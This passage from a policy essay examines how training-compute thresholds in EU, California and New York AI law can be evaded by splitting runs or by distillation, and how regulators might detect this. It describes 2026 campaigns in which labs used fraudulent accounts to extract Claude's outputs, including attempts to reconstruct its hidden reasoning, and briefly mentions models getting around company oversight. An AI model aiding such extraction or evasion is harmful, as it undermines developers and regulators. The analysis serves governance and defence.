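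Low-communication methods reduce how often the copies exchange anything. The best known is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which appeared in 2023. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for many batches, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that early experiments with this method cut communication about 500-fold and matched standard training's performance. In the example above, that would reduce 47 years of exchanges to about five weeks. Later versions send one part of the model at a time while training continues, and can cope with failed chips or a mixture of chip types.

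The early experiments used models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and the method becomes less effective as the number of sites grows, because copies that train separately diverge. Two copies can each find a good solution, but the average of the two can be worse than either, much as the midpoint between two valleys can be the top of a hill. Each site, or small group of sites, also needs enough memory to hold the whole model.

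One of the largest public runs of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model released in 2026. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow connections held them up very little. At twenty training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a model of that size takes

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.44 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations.

This is about a sixteenth of the European threshold and roughly a five-hundredth of the 3 × 10^26 that Vladimir Nesov guessed for Claude Fable 5.0. Even training on three times as much text would leave the model far below both legal thresholds.

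Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) found in a simulation that sites too small to require registration under current proposals could together exceed the existing compute thresholds, at extra cost. Because the result depends on extrapolating from published experiments to much larger runs, it gives regulators reason to take the possibility seriously but doesn't show that anyone has done this or could do it cheaply. The finding is a bigger problem for a ban like the one in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues than for the present disclosure rules, since developers have little reason to accept slower, less efficient training just to avoid disclosure.

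A regulator also can't assume that a developer who trains in several places is hiding something. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of California's first bill, points out that companies want to combine data centres because no single place can supply enough electricity. Universities and startups want to pool small clusters, and export controls give Chinese developers a reason to make the most of the chips they have. Rahman cites a study by Sevilla and Troynikov that concluded a developer could link 23 large data centres over 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Nobody could overlook facilities of that size, and the developer could declare the total.

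### How cloud records could reveal a split run

Seferis and Fist call deliberately splitting training to evade a threshold "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit. The term also covers disguising training as other work. The splitting can be done through successive jobs, or through parallel jobs under different accounts or with different cloud providers. They argue that cloud companies could detect nearly all compute structuring, mostly with information they already have.

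Their argument rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Those providers can record the chips, running time, network traffic and energy use of each job without looking at the customer's code or data.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator, using identifiers in place of names.
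5. A developer wants to finish within about eighteen months. If splitting a run stretched it to three years or more, the method would count as a success, because the model would be out of date by then.

The method first classifies each job by comparing it with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines. A job is "training" if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it as training. A job over one or two limits is "potentially training", and a job under all three is neither, unless declared. The limit on total operations must be much lower than the legal threshold, because the aim is to find pieces of a run. For a threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

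This step makes disguise difficult. The real training still needs its operations, so adding fake activity to a job only raises the total and the rate. Bandwidth is easier to disguise because low-communication methods reduce it, but a job stays on the list if it exceeds any one of the limits.

The second step adds up the compute used by each customer's jobs that might be training, for every period of time. It sums jobs that follow one another, sums parallel jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, and then combines the two totals. If the combined total passes the legal threshold, or the average rate is too high, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

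In the fifteen-stage example, each stage uses 8 × 10^24 operations, which is above the limit of 10^24, so every stage counts toward the sum. The sum passes 10^26 in the thirteenth stage. The rate test would probably put the customer on the list much sooner, during the first stage. To make a run of 10^26 operations take at least three years, a regulator would set the rate limit at about 10^18 operations per second. A stage of 8 × 10^24 operations that lasts thirty days runs at about 3 × 10^18 operations per second, three times that limit.

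The same arithmetic suggests many false alarms. About 2,500 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together reach 10^18. Erben and colleagues describe a cluster with 100,000 chips in 2024, so a job using 2,500 is not very unusual. Because reaching one limit is enough, a company that runs a popular chatbot but trains no models could also end up on the list. Seferis and Fist accept the false alarms because they would rather inspect an innocent customer than miss a dangerous run, and they expect few companies to be large enough to reach the limits. That expectation looks optimistic now that many companies rent large numbers of chips to run AI systems.

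The sum also measures a customer's computing and not the compute behind one model. A company that trained twenty unrelated models with 6 × 10^24 operations each would reach 1.2 × 10^26 without coming near the threshold for any of them. An inspector would have to find out which jobs passed weights to which. (A rule that set a compute allowance for the whole company would avoid this question.)

The opposite mistake is possible when the jobs belong to affiliates, because a cloud provider will treat two subsidiaries as two customers unless it knows who owns them. Erben and colleagues suggest that identity checks could cover corporate structure and beneficial owners, as anti-money-laundering rules do. Without that information, the method would work only against a single company with several accounts. Per-provider limits have a similar weakness. As Hyperdimensional notes, if a provider has to check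 only customers who rent enough computing power for a whole frontier run, anyone can work out how little to rent from each provider to avoid the check. Pooled records are meant to solve this problem.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails when a developer splits training into parallel jobs that exchange hardly any data. The developer might, for example, train the parts of a mixture of experts separately and join them at the end. Researchers have tried this at small scale, but nobody knows whether it would work for a frontier model. Ordinary low-communication training is easier to detect. In the earlier example, even after a 500-fold reduction, each site still exchanges about 375 terabytes over the run, at regular intervals. Newer methods compress the data further, though, so detection is getting harder.

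Seferis and Fist's assumptions leave two more gaps in the method. First, a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to keep records on it. This exception is large because some leading developers own their hardware or belong to the same group as a cloud company. Second, the method fails if even one capable provider refuses to share its records, because the total then leaves out the jobs run there. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such sharing is only partly in place today and that governments in different jurisdictions would have to agree on it.

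They have also not tested the method on real workloads. Public datasets of cloud jobs contain little that resembles frontier training, so nobody can yet say how many runs the method would miss or how many customers it would wrongly flag. They offer a logical argument that the information would be enough if someone collected it all, and this argument is fairly convincing for split runs on rented chips.

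### Checking declared totals and finding undeclared runs

A regulator can start by comparing the developer's parameter-based and hardware-based estimates of training compute, regardless of who owns the chips. Erben and colleagues report that honest estimates by the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and sometimes by a factor of 2. They therefore treat a gap as implausible only when it is more than tenfold. The regulator could add a third estimate based on the electricity the training consumed.

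These comparisons take little effort, and the AI Act already lets the Commission demand the documents. But they can catch only large errors. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations and declared 9 × 10^24 would be wrong by a factor of 1.33, well within the normal disagreement between methods. (The Commission asks providers for estimates accurate to within 30%.) The developer also supplies all the inputs, so it could falsify them to make the estimates agree. Records from a cloud provider would be much stronger evidence because they come from a third party. However, Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act gives regulators the power to demand these records, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. As a modest alternative, they suggest that developers could volunteer their cloud records as proof.

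When a training run is undeclared, a regulator has no figures to compare, so it has to look for people with enough chips to have carried one out. It can use identity checks by cloud providers, a version of which Executive Order 14110 required for foreign customers who trained highly capable models on American infrastructure. It can also map large computing clusters. Companies announce some of their clusters, as Meta did when it bought 350,000 advanced chips, and regulators can find others from satellite images and electricity use.

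The order also required companies to report clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster just below that size, working at 40% of its capacity, could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. The capacity threshold was therefore far too high to ensure that every cluster capable of a frontier run was reported, even if no run was split. A lower threshold would cover more of these clusters, but it would also require many more owners to report.

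Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators investigate any model that does much better on benchmarks than its declared compute would predict. This needs no access to hardware and works equally well whether a run is split across stages, companies or sites. But good engineering can produce the same mismatch as under-reporting compute. Anthropic's figures for 2026 surprised outside experts, and a regulator who relied on the usual relationship between compute and performance might have suspected the company of hiding a large part of its training. The method is useful for choosing which developers to question, but it would be unfair to penalise them based on its results.

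A more ambitious idea is to build chips that log their own activity, so that inspectors could later confirm what they had been used for. This could expose understated and undeclared runs, including those on a developer's own hardware. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the technology would take two to four years to build into chips and servers. Older chips would lack it, and the scheme would need the cooperation of chipmakers, cloud companies, developers and governments in many countries.

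### Chip registries and whistleblowers

A chip registry records who owns advanced AI chips and where they are. It addresses the two largest gaps in cloud records because it includes developers with their own data centres and doesn't depend on providers sharing information about jobs. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that new chips are fairly easy to track because a handful of factories make nearly all of them, using equipment and memory from equally few suppliers. Governments could record each chip when it leaves the factory and follow later sales.

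Chips already in use are much harder to register. Owners have resold some, and smugglers have moved others without leaving formal records. Governments may refuse to declare those in military facilities. A registry that begins today would therefore have gaps for years, although the gaps would matter less as the older chips wore out or became outdated. Barnett also warns that a registry covering 95% of a very large stock may still miss enough chips for a dangerous run, so the share of missing chips is the wrong measure.

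The burden a registry imposes depends mainly on the smallest cluster it covers. A registry of only the largest data centres affects a few well-known companies, but one that has to prevent training across many small sites must also include universities, small businesses and perhaps individual enthusiasts, most of whom will never train anything of interest to a regulator. Barnett accepts that each reduction in the minimum size makes tracking more difficult and more intrusive.

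One way to limit the intrusion is to set the registration threshold by memory as well as speed. Each group of chips that trains a copy of a model has to hold that copy, so a cluster with little memory can only help train a small model or contribute inefficiently. Rahman recommends thresholds for both memory and computing speed, together with chip tracking and forensic accounting to look for the money behind large hardware purchases. Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough. If it isn't, he suggests asking internet providers to look for the traffic of a distributed run, though a capable adversary might evade this, or giving the task to intelligence agencies. Measures like these belong with a treaty that bans training, and would be far out of proportion for a law whose main penalty is a fine for missing paperwork.

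A registry can show that someone could have carried out a large run, but an employee may know whether they did. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and employees can explain things that traffic records don't show, such as that two apparently separate projects were stages of one plan or that a subsidiary existed only to keep compute totals separate. Erben and colleagues propose whistleblower protections for staff at cloud providers as well as at developers. The AI Act already applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act.

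California offers similar protection. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, SB 53 allows whistleblowers to sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Once they have made an initial case, the developer must prove that it acted lawfully. But an analysis by the California Legislature lists removing contractors from these protections among the changes to the bill. That omission is unfortunate because a company that splits a training run is quite likely to give some of the work to contractors.

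Whistleblowing is also hard on the people who do it, even where the law protects them, because a lawsuit against an employer can take years and may end a career in a small industry. Splitting a run also reduces the number of people who know enough to report it. An engineer at one site might see only a job of 8 × 10^24 operations, which is legal and requires no notice. Only those who planned the whole run, paid for it or assembled the final model would know the total, and they usually have the most to lose if it becomes known.

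## Distilling from a developer's own larger model

The rules on split training add up the operations used at each stage of training a model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains a large model, the teacher, and then trains a second, usually smaller model, the student, on the teacher's outputs. The student can start from fresh weights, so these rules count only the operations used to train the student, even if much of its ability comes from a teacher far above the threshold.

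Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to want smaller models, and Epoch AI describes distillation as increasingly standard at leading companies. Meta, for example, distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

### What the teacher passes on

The most direct method uses the teacher's probabilities. In ordinary pre-training, a model reads the start of a passage and predicts the next token, and the text supplies one right answer. After "The surgeon washed her", the text might continue with "hands". A teacher supplies a whole list: perhaps 80% for "hands", 8% for "face", 5% for "hair" and almost nothing for "theorem". By learning to match the list, the student also finds out which wrong answers were nearly right. Developers often combine the two lessons:

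L = (1 − α) × L_text + α × L_teacher

Here L is the loss that training is meant to reduce, L_text is the ordinary prediction loss, and L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The weight α runs from 0, which is ordinary pre-training, to 1, where the student learns only from the teacher. A developer can always read its own model's probabilities, but an outsider usually sees only the model's text.

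The teacher can also write training material, such as worked solutions or explanations, and the student trains on it like any other text. A written token carries less information than a full list of probabilities, but text is easy to store, check and reuse. According to Epoch AI, a stronger model wrote much of the training material for phi-4, using about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training.

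The teacher can also grade or filter the student's training data without writing any of it. Erben and colleagues describe how the research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model. Several models answered a set of prompts, GPT-4o scored the answers, and AllenAI paired better answers with worse ones and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. A large model can similarly filter the web pages used to train a small one.

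The student may keep much of the teacher's ability. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, retained 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Narrow skills seem to need especially little compute to transfer. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, using about 2% of its original training compute. They add that small models still appear less flexible across subjects than larger ones. A student could therefore keep one dangerous skill while losing much of the teacher's breadth, and a regulator who looked only at its average benchmark score would underestimate the danger.

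### How much compute distillation saves

The largest controlled study is *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025). They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. A better teacher usually helped, but past a certain point the student could no longer imitate it and got worse, an effect called the capacity gap.

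Their calculation of the total cost has three terms, which in simplified form are

C ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T.

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens on which each trains. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher over the student's data, and the third is for training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues repeated their comparison with the second and third terms included or left out. When they included the teacher's training, ordinary training always produced a better student for the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size.

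This result means that a company without a large model cannot use distillation to reach a new capability with less total compute, because it would have to train the teacher first. But once it has a teacher, it can produce a second capable model with little compute, possibly below the threshold.

It is less clear how much compute distillation saves. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and used each to teach a student of 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The best teachers improved the student's average accuracy on benchmarks by 4.3% and its prediction of unfamiliar kinds of text by 8.9%. Lu and Liu also trained models of the same size without a teacher, and their results suggest that a developer could get similar gains that way by training on roughly 70 to 90 billion tokens. Distillation therefore cuts the compute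 for the student's own training by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.8. This slightly overstates the benefit, because Lu and Liu chose the best value of α separately for each measure.

Running the teacher can take more compute than distillation saves. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the second term of the formula is 2 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^10) = 8 × 10^20 operations, and training the student takes another 5 × 10^20. The total of 1.3 × 10^21 exceeds the 9 × 10^20 operations that ordinary training on 90 billion tokens would take.

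Pistillo and Villalobos gave a much higher estimate at the end of 2024, writing that distillation and related techniques might cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. They based this largely on the size difference between older student models and their teachers. TinyBERT, for instance, was 7.5 times smaller than BERT. That ratio doesn't measure how much compute the student would have needed without a teacher. One dataset they plotted compares distilled models with ordinary ones, and the best distilled models in it matched the ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

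None of these experiments comes near a legal threshold. Even a model at the top of both of Busbridge and colleagues' ranges would take about 4 × 10^22 operations, 1/250 of the European threshold. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) notes that academic work on distillation in pre-training that uses very large amounts of compute remains limited. The controlled studies also measure pre-training, and the school mathematics result suggests that savings on a single skill may be far larger. A tenfold saving looks too high as a general figure for pre-training, but nobody has shown that it is too high for every capability a legislator might worry about.

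### Whether the teacher's training should count

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The teacher then writes 2 trillion tokens of text, at a cost of

2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24.

A student with 75 billion parameters trains on that text once, at a cost of

6 × (7.5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23.

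If the law leaves out the teacher's training, the student's total is 2.9 × 10^24, less than a third of the European threshold. Including that training raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both the European and American thresholds. This is a 42-fold increase, far larger than any dispute over measurement would produce.

Leaving the teacher's compute out of the count hides where the student's capability came from. Epoch AI argues that the teacher's compute largely determines what the student can learn, and Busbridge and colleagues' finding about the teacher's loss supports this. A regulator who sees 2.9 × 10^24 operations would expect a model well behind the frontier. If the student matches the teacher on the tasks that matter, the regulator is wrong, and the developer knew from the start that this estimate would be too low.

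Including the teacher's compute in the student's total also has awkward results. A tiny student that suggests words on a phone keyboard, trained with 10^21 operations, would count as a frontier model. If the company made twenty students like the one in the example, their declared totals would add up to about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, although the company had used only 1.8 × 10^26. Someone would also have to decide whether the teacher's own teacher counts.

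The combined compute of teacher and student isn't a good guide to the student's ability. In Lu and Liu's experiments with teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter teacher took almost five times as much compute as the 1.7-billion-parameter one, but it improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for the smaller teacher. Ranking the two students by combined compute would have put the less accurate one first.

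A compromise that divided the teacher's compute among its students would reward a company for making more of them. With twenty students, each would be assigned 6 × 10^24 operations from the teacher, for a total of 8.9 × 10^24, and all twenty would fall just below the European threshold.

It seems better to treat the teacher's compute as a reason to examine the student than to add it to the student's total. A rule could apply when the teacher was above the threshold and the student kept much of its ability. This avoids the double counting, but the regulator then needs a test of how much ability is enough to trigger the rule.

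### What the European and American rules count

The AI Act's recital on cumulative compute lists synthetic data generation but does not mention teacher models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers need not count the compute used to train a teacher model, but they must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public. The student model in the example therefore has a total of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

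That total must also include text the developer generated and threw away. If the company kept only one in ten of the teacher's documents, it would have to generate 20 trillion tokens to get its 2 trillion. That would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and put the student above the threshold. Counting the rejected text makes sense because careful filtering improves a dataset. However, the guidelines exclude failed experiments in generating data, and a developer might describe a rejected batch as one of those.

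The guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, since providers may be unable to tell it from other public text. This exclusion is reasonable for text that others posted online, but harder to justify when the developer generated the data itself and knows how much compute that took. The company in the example could reduce the student's total to 9 × 10^23 by publishing the 2 trillion tokens, although this would also give its competitors the dataset.

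Oddly, the total also depends on the student's starting point. If the company builds the student from some of the teacher's layers, the guidelines count the teacher's training because the student reuses its weights, and the total rises to about 1.2 × 10^26. Two students of equal ability could have totals that differ by a factor of about forty. The Court of Justice might also read the recital more broadly than the Commission does. Cumulative compute covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and training a teacher only to teach one student fits those words rather well.

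Erben and colleagues would instead count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would exclude the compute used to create datasets that other models could reuse. Generating the 2 trillion tokens would therefore probably not count, and neither would GPT-4o's grading of answers for Tülu. They do count the compute of a teacher that supplies probabilities. But a developer can store those probabilities and use them for several students, as in one of the cases Busbridge and colleagues analysed, so reusability does not clearly separate text from probabilities.

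They also suggest that developers could skip detailed tracking of activities that together take less than 20% of total training compute, but generating the data takes 69% in the example. Generating the text takes more compute than training on it whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student and the student trains on each token once.

The American state laws don't mention synthetic data or teacher models, and a student with fresh weights is hard to describe as a modified version of its teacher. The most natural compute total for the student is therefore 9 × 10^23 operations. The company still has company-wide duties because of the teacher, but it can release the student without a report.

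### The distillation clause that New York repealed

New York briefly had a rule for this case. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model that a developer produced by distilling one of the first kind, if the student's own compute cost was above $5 million. The act covered a student because of its teacher's status, rather than by adding the teacher's operations to the student's, and the $5 million minimum excluded trivial students.

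The act's $5 million minimum was probably too high to cover the student in the example. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the student's training costs about $1.3 million. The act counted only the final training run, but even adding the cost of generating the data brings the total to only about $4 million. A student's final run would have needed about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to reach $5 million, and falling chip prices would have raised that figure every year.

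The definition of distillation had gaps as well:

- It covered only "supervised" learning, so a developer could argue that it left out reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's attempts.
- The student had to be smaller than the teacher. Lu and Liu's best benchmark result came from a teacher of the same size as the student.
- The student needed "similar or equivalent capabilities", which a specialist that kept only one of the teacher's skills might not have.
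- The teacher had to be above the compute and cost thresholds itself, so a student's student was outside the clause.

The governor signed this version on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. The amendment she signed in March 2026 repealed and replaced the whole article. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the new definition dropped the distillation clause along with the $100 million test. The repeal makes it harder to argue that the present law covers student models by implication, because the legislature removed wording that covered them.

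Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed two stronger rules. The first would cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student's training used. The second would divide the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces training compute. They estimate that factor at ten, which would lower the threshold to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

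| Rule | How it treats the student | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Commission's guidelines | Adds the writing of non-public data | 2.9 × 10^24; below 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues' proposal | Leaves out reusable text | 9 × 10^23; below 10^25 |
| California and New York now | Counts the student's own training | 9 × 10^23; below 10^26 |
| New York as passed in 2025 | Covers students of a frontier model that cost over $5 million | Outside, at about $1.3 million |
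| Pistillo and Villalobos, first proposal | Covers every student of a teacher above the threshold | Covered |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, second proposal | Divides the threshold by ten | Covered in the EU if the data counts; not in the US |

Only the first proposal certainly covers the example, but it would also cover the phone keyboard. Adding a minimum based on the student's operations, set well below the $5 million equivalent, would exclude very small students and keep most of the proposal's benefit. The second proposal depends too heavily on the tenfold figure.

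### A teacher that the company never releases

In the cases discussed so far, the regulator can see the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher, which the developer trains above the threshold, keeps private, and uses to produce a below-threshold student that it sells. Whether this evades a law depends on when the law's duties begin.

New York's duties begin when training begins, so a large developer must have its disclosure statement in place before it develops the teacher model. Under the New York State Senate's amended text, the developer's safety framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must submit summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. California requires the same summaries, according to Cooley.

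The public learns less, because a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for some purpose other than development or evaluation. The developer therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a teacher model that it uses only internally. The amended act also does not expressly require the developer to disclose which student models it has trained. The 2025 version came closer by requiring the developer's safety protocol to describe tests of whether someone could use the model to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

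That earlier version tied most of its duties to deployment, which it defined more broadly, as using a frontier model or making it available to others. It exempted training or developing "the frontier model". Running a teacher to write training data for a different model arguably falls outside that exemption, so a company might have had to meet the safety duties before it started distilling. The amendment removed this possibility too, although its rules on internal use partly make up for this.

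The AI Act is weaker here because its duties for general-purpose models depend on a model being placed on the market. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission's guidelines likewise refer to notification for models that a provider trains "with a view to" placing them on the market. A company that intends to keep its teacher model in-house can say that it does not plan to market it.

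The company might not win that argument. Another recital of the Act exempts a company's own model from the duties if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties. The Commission could argue that the teacher was essential to making the student. The company would reply that its customers use only the student, and that the teacher's work ended before the first sale. If the company is right, the 1.2 × 10^26 operations count for neither model, and nobody has to assess the systemic risk of either unless the Commission designates the student. If the company later sells access to the teacher in Europe, even to a few business customers, the teacher is then on the market and all the duties apply to it.

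## Distilling from another company's model

When the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer usually doesn't know how much computation the teacher's training took. The developer sends the teacher questions over the internet and gets text back. It rarely sees the teacher's probabilities, and many companies also hide part of a model's reasoning from customers. The student therefore learns less from each answer, but its developer doesn't have to pay to build the teacher.

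When a developer distills another company's model, very little compute counts toward a cumulative threshold. Asking Claude questions does not modify Claude, so the American state laws count only the student's own training. The European Commission's guidelines might also count the compute used to generate the answers, because the answers are synthetic data that isn't public, but the student's developer can't calculate that figure without knowing the teacher's size.

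The figure would be small anyway. Suppose a company collects 150 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 3 × 10^11 tokens, from a model that uses 450 billion parameters on each token (Vladimir Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models). Generating them takes

2 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 2.7 × 10^23 operations,

which is under 3% of the European threshold.

A student model could easily stay below that threshold even with this compute added. Particle News reports that Z.AI, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, said it trained its 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 model on 28.5 trillion tokens. If GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters on each token, its pre-training took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Adding the compute for the answers in the example would bring the total to 7.1 × 10^24. Only heavy reinforcement learning would take it past 10^25.

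### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

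MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot AI had over 3.4 million exchanges on a wider range of skills, including data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges, but it used some of them to have Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Such grades can guide a student model's reinforcement learning.

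Anthropic attributed the accounts to the laboratories by matching IP addresses and request metadata. In DeepSeek's case, it traced accounts to particular researchers. This is fairly good evidence of who sent the requests, but it can't show what the laboratories gained from the answers.

Particle News reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to American lawmakers in February, saying that DeepSeek employees had used disguised routes to collect outputs from American models.

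The numbers then grew quickly. Anthropic wrote to two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers December 2025 to August 2026. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the report names seven laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of them by Alibaba. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection.

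The laboratories also used sources other than fake accounts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and some bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers.

The American government has largely adopted the companies' account. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said the distillation campaigns had run since at least late 2024,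 probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had targeted models from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

According to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China's government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. An academic reply from Fudan University, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have relabelled as theft. Anthropic also calls distillation widely used and legitimate, but the two sides disagree about whether taking American models' answers was wrong and how much difference it made.

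### How much capability the campaigns supplied

Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three agencies go further and call distillation the core of those companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". A joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and another congressional committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, by contrast, says that public evidence shows little effect.

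The agencies report billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, so 2,000 tokens per exchange is a reasonable guess, though it may be too high. The last column of the table compares each campaign's estimated token count with the 28.5 trillion tokens used to train GLM-5.

| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Tokens, at 2,000 per exchange | Share of 28.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.001% |
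| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.02% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.09% |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 302 billion | 1.1% |

None of these campaigns could have supplied a model's general knowledge of language and the world. The laboratories must have got that from ordinary pre-training, which they did on their own or rented chips. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) cites a New York Times article according to which a company needs a fairly powerful system of its own before another model's outputs are much use to it.

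But well-chosen answers can improve a model more than their share of tokens suggests. A little synthetic data can greatly improve a narrow skill, as it did in the school mathematics example from Erben and colleagues. The campaigns also concentrated on skills that are hard to learn from web pages, such as planning a long programming task and recovering from errors. Besides collecting text to imitate, laboratories used Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic, and a student model can attempt each task many times.

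Lambert's position is plausible for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, unless the grading was unusually valuable, but less so for Alibaba's 151 million. Companies don't usually keep collecting data on that scale if it makes no difference to their models. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model also suggests that it valued the answers. Neither fact shows how much worse the student models would have been without those answers.

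Kimi K3 is the case with the most at stake. Moonshot released it on 16 July and promised performance close to that of Fable 5 at a fraction of the cost, according to Fortune (2026), and one independent ranking placed it first. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use only five weeks earlier, on 9 June. That is very little time to pre-train the largest open model yet released, so if Moonshot used Fable 5's answers, it probably did so in post-training. Even if the White House's accusation is true, distillation may therefore explain only the performance K3 gained at that stage.

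All the strongest claims also come from parties that stand to gain from them. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls on chips. In its February report, it argues that the laboratories' rapid progress is no evidence against those controls, because the progress partly came from American models. That may be right, but Anthropic supports it with counts of exchanges and descriptions of their content, and does not measure any student model before and after distillation.

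A direct test would give two copies of the same base model the same amount of post-training, but train only one on a stronger model's answers. The difference in their performance would be the effect of distillation. The accused companies could run this test with their own data. An outside laboratory could run a similar one with a published model and answers it had permission to use, though it would have to guess how the companies had filtered theirs.

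### Whether the crackdown or the chip shortage slowed Chinese laboratories

If distillation supplied a lot of capability, stopping it should slow the developers that rely on it. A Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), appears to show this happening. According to the report, Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay.

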